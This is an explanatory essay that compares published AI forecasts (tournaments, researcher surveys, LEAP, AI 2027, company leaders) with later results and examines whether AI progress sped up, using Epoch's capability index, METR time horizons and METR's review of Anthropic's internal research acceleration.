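Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs of the time, told *Wired* in May 2014 that a computer might beat the best human players in about ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, less than two years later. Most later forecasts of what AI could do also put advances too late, especially in mathematics. But people who followed AI closely predicted most benchmark scores for 2025 fairly well. Some company leaders expected too much too soon, and forecasts of AI's economic and social effects erred in both directions.

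The table lists some of the best-documented forecasts. FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. LEAP is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members regularly answer questions about AI.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
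| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | 2014 | Computers beat the best Go players in about ten years | March 2016 | Late |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 2016 | AI outperforms radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Not by 2021 | Early |
| 89 superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% chance of a Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | July 2025 | Late |
| Domain experts in the same tournament | 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | July 2025 | Late |
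| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Did not happen | Early |
| AI researchers, median | December 2024 | AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize rank in about 2054 | September 2026 | Late |
| AI Digest respondents, median | End of 2024 | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Close |
| AI Digest respondents, median | End of 2024 | Annual revenue of $16 billion for three AI companies by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Late |
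| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Early |
| Benjamin Todd | August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Late |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 10% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 | September 2026 | Late |
| LEAP experts, median | April–May 2026 | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably late |

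If a forecaster gave a low probability to something that then happened, "late" means the forecaster thought it would probably happen after the date in question. The rows are not a random sample. The surveys and tournaments are better evidence than the single remarks because their organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of them concerned the performance of AI systems, and these are the probabilities that each group gave to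 the results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were not independent, because all of them depended on better language models. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' forecast, since they gave it nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

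The same superforecasters and experts expected clean technology to advance faster than it did. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50, and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

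In all six comparisons, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, so their better AI forecasts may reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress more than special insight. Across all questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate.

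Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says these rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but the evidence doesn't show that it beat the rule that extended the trend. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so the AI results don't show whose forecasts for 2100 deserve more trust.

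Open Philanthropy examined a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus and found that, even with cash prizes on offer, participants had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, though not on every other measure.

### What AI researchers expected

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, in which 352 researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, from writing school essays to folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed those forecasts after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and judged that the respondents had got the overall pace "just right".

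The researchers also gave dates for high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Nobody can score those dates yet, but they have moved a long way in both directions. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports on a 2019 survey of some of the 2016 respondents, whose date for a 50% chance of such machines had moved from 2062 to 2076. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one.

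The recontacted researchers moved their forecast of human-level AI 14 years later just as laboratories were building the first large language models. In the year after ChatGPT's release, a later group moved the forecast 13 years earlier. Some of this second change could come from a different mix of respondents, because the 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two.

### Millennium Prize problems

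The forecast that missed by the most years was about mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts ran another survey, of 1,580 researchers, summarised in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts asked them when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), in which Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened. In the 2023 survey, researchers had put such a solution 27 years away, in about 2050, so the forecast date had moved later despite another year of progress.

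On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of these problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. The agents proved that it can. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can form a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes groups of agents working on different versions of the problem. The successful group, of about 10,000 agents, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

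A second Millennium problem was solved on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check that compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

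People played a part in both proofs. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, moved agents onto it when a related problem was solved, and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. But the agents found the argument themselves, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls them autonomous. Alpöge's proof took months of expert guidance, according to press reports summarized in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but produced a new result. A strict reader might therefore credit the first proof to AI and the second to AI and people working together, but one proof by AI is enough to make the survey's median forecast about 28 years too late.

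If the chance had been the same every year, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026, so one surprise could be bad luck. But in October OpenAI released 377 more mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt, which makes the September proof look much less like a fluke.

For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts from computer science, economics, policy research and industry answered a similar question by estimating the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. They gave it a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. These forecasts imply even odds by about 2037 or 2038, long before 2054, though their question was easier because substantial help was enough. The September proof came about a year after they answered. Their 2027 forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, where zero is perfect. Todd gave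 a 7% chance by December 2027 and now calls that "woefully off".

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw such progress. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, a series of monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the organisers can see how forecasts change as results come in.

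Todd joined in August 2025 and forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected lower scores. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, more than three years ahead of Todd's forecast. AI also beat Todd's forecast on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. Todd forecast a best score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for all three groups, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

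The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, asked about time horizons between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

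When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and less than half an hour below the other two forecasts. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and that still seemed on track in October.

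The experts' two answers imply very different rates of progress. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026 takes a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had originally measured for 2019 to early 2025. But going from 1.5 hours to 8 during 2030 takes a doubling only about every 20 months. The experts extended the old trend for the rest of the year and then assumed something close to a sharp slowdown. They may have had reasons to expect one, or they may have treated 8 hours as a distant round number without working out when the trend would reach it.

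In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected much slower AI progress than the experts did. But by 2026 they expected the 8-hour mark two years earlier than LEAP's experts did. They also expected AGI slightly earlier. The panel defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if so, expected them to agree in 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. The experts' 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. With that included, their even-odds date is about 2057.

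Asking forecasters to predict the panel's future opinion has caused confusion before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented 23% as the chance of a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. Forecasters had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the best description of 2030. A forecaster could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose it and still think it had almost no chance of being the most popular choice. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

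### Forecasters who were close

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, invited people to predict AI's progress in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 respondents, whose median forecasts for the end of that year were mostly close to the results:

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
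| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |

FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified were easier to predict than the starting scores suggest. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored much higher on both, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). About two-thirds of respondents answered after the announcement. Some of the others may have foreseen the leap, but most of the people behind the accurate median forecast for FrontierMath started from a score of 24% rather than 2%.

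The respondents were also unusual. They came mainly through the AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Several months later, most LEAP members predicted a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than these respondents had correctly predicted for the end of 2025. But within the AI Digest group, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so accurate benchmark forecasts for one year apparently don't settle when machines will do every job.

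The respondents' forecasts were furthest off for Cybench, where they guessed too low. Some had ignored the trend and reasoned that the tasks looked hard, while others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores in hacking. For SWE-bench Verified they guessed too high, because they expected companies to train models specifically for such a prominent test and quickly reach its practical ceiling of about 90%. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was puzzled that the scores had not gone higher. By its count, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, but no single model had solved that many.

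### The *AI 2027* scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with what had happened. They estimated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 100% means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 50% means that it was half as fast.

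Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions and estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so an advance that took a year in the scenario took about 18 months in reality. They published this figure, an average over categories, although the average over individual predictions was higher, at 75%, and the median was 84%. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their estimate to about 75%, or 16 months. Todd gives a range of 70 to 90%, citing the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

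One apparent miss came from a mistake in a graph. METR's 80% time horizon for coding had grown at 66% of the pace shown by the curve that accompanied the scenario, but at 104% of the pace that the group's model implied. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was clearly slower than predicted. AI companies' use of their own AI had also sped up their research less than predicted, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

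AI 2027 gave early dates partly because it described the course of events its authors thought most likely, and those dates were earlier than their median forecasts. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

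### Company leaders

Heads of AI companies have made some of the best-known forecasts that proved too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted four as missed. The four were Hinton's, Musk's, one by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and one by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The prediction it counted as correct was the Olympiad gold medal. The site deliberately picks the most publicized predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

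Todd judges company leaders much less harshly than the Ledger does, finding them only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers should have expected anything promised in six months to take six to 18. Both assessments can be right, because something promised for December that arrives the following June is a miss on the Ledger but only six months late. But Todd's rule is generous to the leaders, because if something promised in six months takes 18, progress has run at a third of the promised pace, which is a worse record than *AI 2027*'s.

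Whether a prediction counts as correct can depend heavily on who grades it. The Ledger counts Altman's prediction that AI agents would "join the workforce" as a miss. *AI 2027* made a similar prediction, that in 2025 coding agents would work more like employees and begin to transform their profession, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged it fairly accurate. Both predictions are vague about how many agents would be enough and how much work they would have to do.

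### Why Todd's own forecasts were late

In a March 2025 article, Todd argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers said it repeated company hype. Todd now counts about three of the article's estimates for the end of 2026 as on track and three or four as too slow. Of the formal forecasts Todd made for LEAP, three fell within the stated range and the other two were far too slow.

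Todd's early 2025 forecasts were often too low. One of the three main reasons Todd gives is that nobody knew then whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the new trend. Choosing the midpoint was a reasonable hedge, but it meant that the forecast would miss whichever trend continued.

Todd also misread benchmark scores. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it more like one from 10% to 12%. Since no score can exceed 100%, the odds (the ratio of problems solved to problems failed) are a better measure. FrontierMath's best score rose from 2% at the end of 2024 to about 40% a year later, which multiplied the odds by about 33. Multiplying them by 33 again gives 96% for the end of 2026, while adding another 38 percentage points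 gives only 78%. The best score had reached 94% by September. The match is partly luck, because the calculation uses just two earlier scores, and o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% within weeks of the first.

The third mistake was about mathematics, where Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Other forecasters may well have reasoned the same way, and they could have learned little from the benchmark data about how wide the gap would be.

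Todd says that the first two mistakes were corrected by the end of 2025 and that the forecasts improved afterwards. Some other experienced forecasters kept predicting advances too late. Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, made new predictions in mid-January 2026. In her review of them, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she admits that by early March her forecast of the 50% time horizon for the whole year already looked clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer that prediction seemed to have been wrong, though a closer look made this less clear.

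### Effects on the economy and society

Revenue grew even faster than the optimists expected. The AI Digest respondents predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which supplied an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents multiplied this figure by two or three. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, so even tripling the correct figure, to $19.2 billion, would have given too low a forecast.

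*AI 2027* did better for 2025, forecasting $18 billion for the leading company when the figure for OpenAI was about $20 billion. It forecast that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The superforecasters on LEAP expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but according to Todd they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies at the end of the year was $225 billion, which may be too high.

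Most LEAP members expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. These results are compatible because $30 billion in revenue is only about 0.1% of the American economy. AI companies can double their revenue several times before it shows up in national statistics.

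Forecasters did worst on dangers and on public opinion. The AI Digest respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give real help to people with only basic training. The respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, up from about 0.4%, but only about 0.6% did. Some had expected job losses and fears about safety to alarm people much sooner.

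LEAP has also asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts who answered both times raised their average rating from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

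## Has AI progress jumped, speeded up or kept to its trend?

On most measures, AI has improved faster since 2024 than before, and progress in Anthropic's models seems to have speeded up again since October 2025. Some measures also show a jump, but on the ECI it equals a few months of progress at the earlier rate, far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires to count a jump as a discontinuity. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, and none of the scales has a natural unit.

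| Measure | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Change of slope in 2024, with a small jump |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Change of slope in 2024, with a jump of uncertain size |
| Epoch AI's mathematics index | Change of slope in 2024, with a jump of uncertain size |
| WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems | Neither, though with little early data |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI, Anthropic's models only | Further change of slope from October 2025 |
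| The same index, all developers' models | Probably a smaller change of slope |
| Open-ended research tasks | No verdict, because the tests are too new |

### Predicting scores that a curve has not seen

Epoch AI's April 2026 study tested how well eight curves predicted later scores in each of four data series. The simplest was a straight line. Another was a line whose slope changed once, at a date fitted to the data. A third used separate lines for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and for all other models. The remaining five bent upwards, some only slightly and one, a hyperbola, to infinity. For time horizons, the study used the logarithm, so a straight line in that case means exponential growth.

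The researchers decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors in predicting up to six months ahead. They squared each error, averaged the squares and took the square root, which penalises one large miss more than several small ones. They then left out single observations to see whether a different curve would perform best. A company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster, so they also repeated the test with only the main numbered releases of three companies, and with daily values filled in between releases. The main findings held in all of these checks.

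The pair of lines predicted best on three of the four series: the ECI, time horizons and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. Each line has its own level and slope, so the pair can show both a jump and a change of slope. Both appeared, with reasoning models starting above the old line and then improving two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves predicted individual series nearly as well, so the data don't establish the exact rate or shape of progress.

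The result also doesn't identify the cause, because companies made several changes within a few months. They began training models to reason at length, let them do more computing per answer, and used much more reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour passes a check. The comparison also relies partly on hindsight, because the analysts sorted models into two groups once they knew that reasoning models had done well. A forecaster in early 2024 had no second group to fit a trend line to.

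A single straight line predicted scores best on WeirdML V2. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in their recent training. But the series includes only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a modest change could easily go undetected.

### How much faster?

The best-known figures come from an earlier analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record on the ECI. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that met at a break, tried 5,000 dates for the break, and found that 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast. The 90% interval for this ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the break could lie between March 2023 and August 2024. In 2,000 resampled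 versions of the data, two lines scored better than one about 90% of the time on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, and about 80% of the time on a stricter one.

This analysis could not detect a jump because its two lines had to meet, so a sudden rise would have shown up as a steeper slope. The analysts also didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential.

The scores indicate how large a jump could have been. The largest step since GPT-4 came between September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.4, and December, when the full o1 model scored 142.3. At the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year, the expected gain over those 96 days was 2.2 points. The extra 3.7 points equal about five months of progress at that rate and are similar in size to the uncertainty in each score.

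A jump equal to ten years of progress would have required a gain of more than 83 points at once, but the record rose by only about 50 points over the four years. As with chess and AlexNet, the absence of such a jump is therefore weak evidence against sudden progress.

The change of slope also depends partly on the starting point. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and 13 months later the record was only 127.3. That lull made the years before the break look slower. On the fitted lines, AI in November 2025 was 1.4 years ahead of the old trend. A line that starts at GPT-4's score and rises at the old rate of 8.3 points a year reaches 148 by then. The actual record was 154, which is only about eight months ahead. Progress did speed up after April 2024, but some of the gain made up for the lull.

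### Time horizons

METR's time horizons show a similar change. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced a set of 170 tasks with one of 228. These are the doubling times of the 50% time horizon on each set:

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling every 196 days multiplies the time horizon by 3.6 a year, doubling every 131 days by about 7, and doubling every 89 days by about 17. Growth is faster in the periods that start later, as it would be if the slope had changed. But the new set has only 11 record-setting models in all, so the figure since 2024 depends on very few points.

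Changing the tasks made progress since 2023 look faster, even though most of the models were the same in both sets. The estimated time horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the human time for the rest.

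The measurements then became too imprecise to distinguish the possible rates. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours in November 2025. Seventy-three days later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6. By then, the time horizon would have reached about 6.5 hours if it doubled every 196 days, 7.4 hours if it doubled every 131 days, and 8.8 hours if it doubled every 89 days. METR estimated 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes all three predictions. The strongest models were succeeding at nearly every task in the set, so their results couldn't show how much they had improved.

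Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in October 2026 METR's fitted doubling time for time horizons since 2023 was 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. Several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had no published time horizon. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a plateau, but with intervals this wide, exponential growth is hard to tell from growth with a gradually shortening doubling time.

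### Was Mythos a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. The company keeps its own version of the ECI, which probably includes more benchmarks than Epoch AI's. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year on that index, and Mythos added roughly six months' worth of progress in two months.

Anthropic's own calculations show that a single model is weak evidence of faster progress. If the trend is split at Opus 4.5, its index rises by 15.5 points a year before the split and 28.8 after it, or 1.9 times as fast. Splitting the trend one model later, at Opus 4.6, gives 15.7 and 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times as fast. Both results depend on Mythos's high score. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old trend.

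Todd adds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos looked close to the existing trend when outside analysts converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic's models had been behind the industry's best on that scale, so catching up could be a jump for Anthropic without being one for AI as a whole.

Todd thought the two most plausible explanations were that Mythos was a fluke or that Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost customers about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. A company can't repeat such an increase every two months, so later models would improve at roughly the old rate. AI might also have made Anthropic's researchers more productive. But Todd estimated that it had raised the overall rate of progress by a factor of only about 1.2, too little to explain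 the result, and Anthropic credited the advance to human research.

Todd also suggested watching Mythos's 80% time horizon, which should have been around six hours if Anthropic's index was a good guide. In May, METR published a figure of just over three hours. That was still about twice the previous best, but a smaller leap than the index had implied.

Later models gave better evidence than Mythos alone of whether progress had jumped or speeded up. If Mythos had been a single jump, later models should have improved at the old rate from the new level. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models could fit a single jump, but that this explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are added to the graph. Including the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Released and unreleased models have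 to be dated in the same way, however, because a company has a model for weeks or months before releasing it. Dating old models by their release and new ones by their completion would exaggerate the speed-up.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The unreleased models came to light through an investigation by METR, which sent staff to work inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Their combined hours equalled those of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

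METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. That earlier period mostly falls after the 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI found, so this would be a second acceleration. In the central measurement, Anthropic's index has grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. If time horizons had also grown 1.9 times as fast, their doubling time would have fallen from 129 days to about 68.

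AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The estimate concerns only scores on well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link between those scores and broader abilities uncertain.

With all developers' models included, the speed-up is only 1.4 times. If that also applied to Epoch AI's index, the record would now be rising by about 22 points a year, compared with 8 before April 2024. METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its recent rise looks steeper than it was and 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's models are better than their scores suggest and 1.9 could be sound.

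METR guesses that AI itself causes most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR calls the judgement substantially uncertain and says that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. But it is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, which weighs against one of Todd's two favoured explanations. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

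Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

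Because of the redactions, readers can see the growth rate but must largely take METR's word for the attribution. METR had some reason to be lenient, because it could lose future access by criticising a company, but it published conclusions that Anthropic might not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

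### Scales without a natural unit

All these findings assume that a point on an index means the same amount of progress at every level. A degree of temperature has a physical meaning, but a point on the ECI gets its size from a formula. In the version that Epoch AI used for its mathematics index, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and another raises it to 88%. The formula treats these two one-unit gains in ability as equal, but they may not be equal in reality. Epoch AI then set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

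Another formula could keep every model in the same order and still turn a bend into a straight line. Time horizons, for example, can be measured in hours or in doublings. Opus 4.6 added about seven hours to Opus 4.5's record of five, which is more than all earlier progress combined. But that was only about 1.3 doublings, compared with roughly 13 between GPT-2, whose time horizon was about two seconds, and Opus 4.5. Few people would call one update the greatest advance in the history of AI, so counting doublings, which is a logarithmic scale, seems more sensible, though that choice is a matter of judgement.

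Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 require several steps of reasoning, which the new models were good at. If these tests also separate similar models more sharply than the old ones did, steady progress could look faster after 2024. The formula corrects for this only if ability and score follow the same S-shaped relation on every benchmark, and real benchmarks fit that pattern only roughly. METR's task set could have the same weakness, because it combines very short tasks with much longer ones. The ECI and the time horizon may therefore share an error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

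Despite this objection, analysts can still use the indices to tell which model is better, and the curves they fitted did predict later scores. A company that wants to know when models will reach 160 points doesn't need each point to represent an equal amount of intelligence. The objection is much more serious for the claim that AI improved twice as fast, because that claim requires equal units.

Todd also looked at revenue, because money has a natural unit. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Combined growth can accelerate like this even if no company speeds up. If a company with 90% of the market grows 3.5-fold every year and its smaller rival grows tenfold, their total revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third,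 because the faster company becomes a larger part of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so much of the apparent acceleration could have come from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

### When the scoring rule creates the leap

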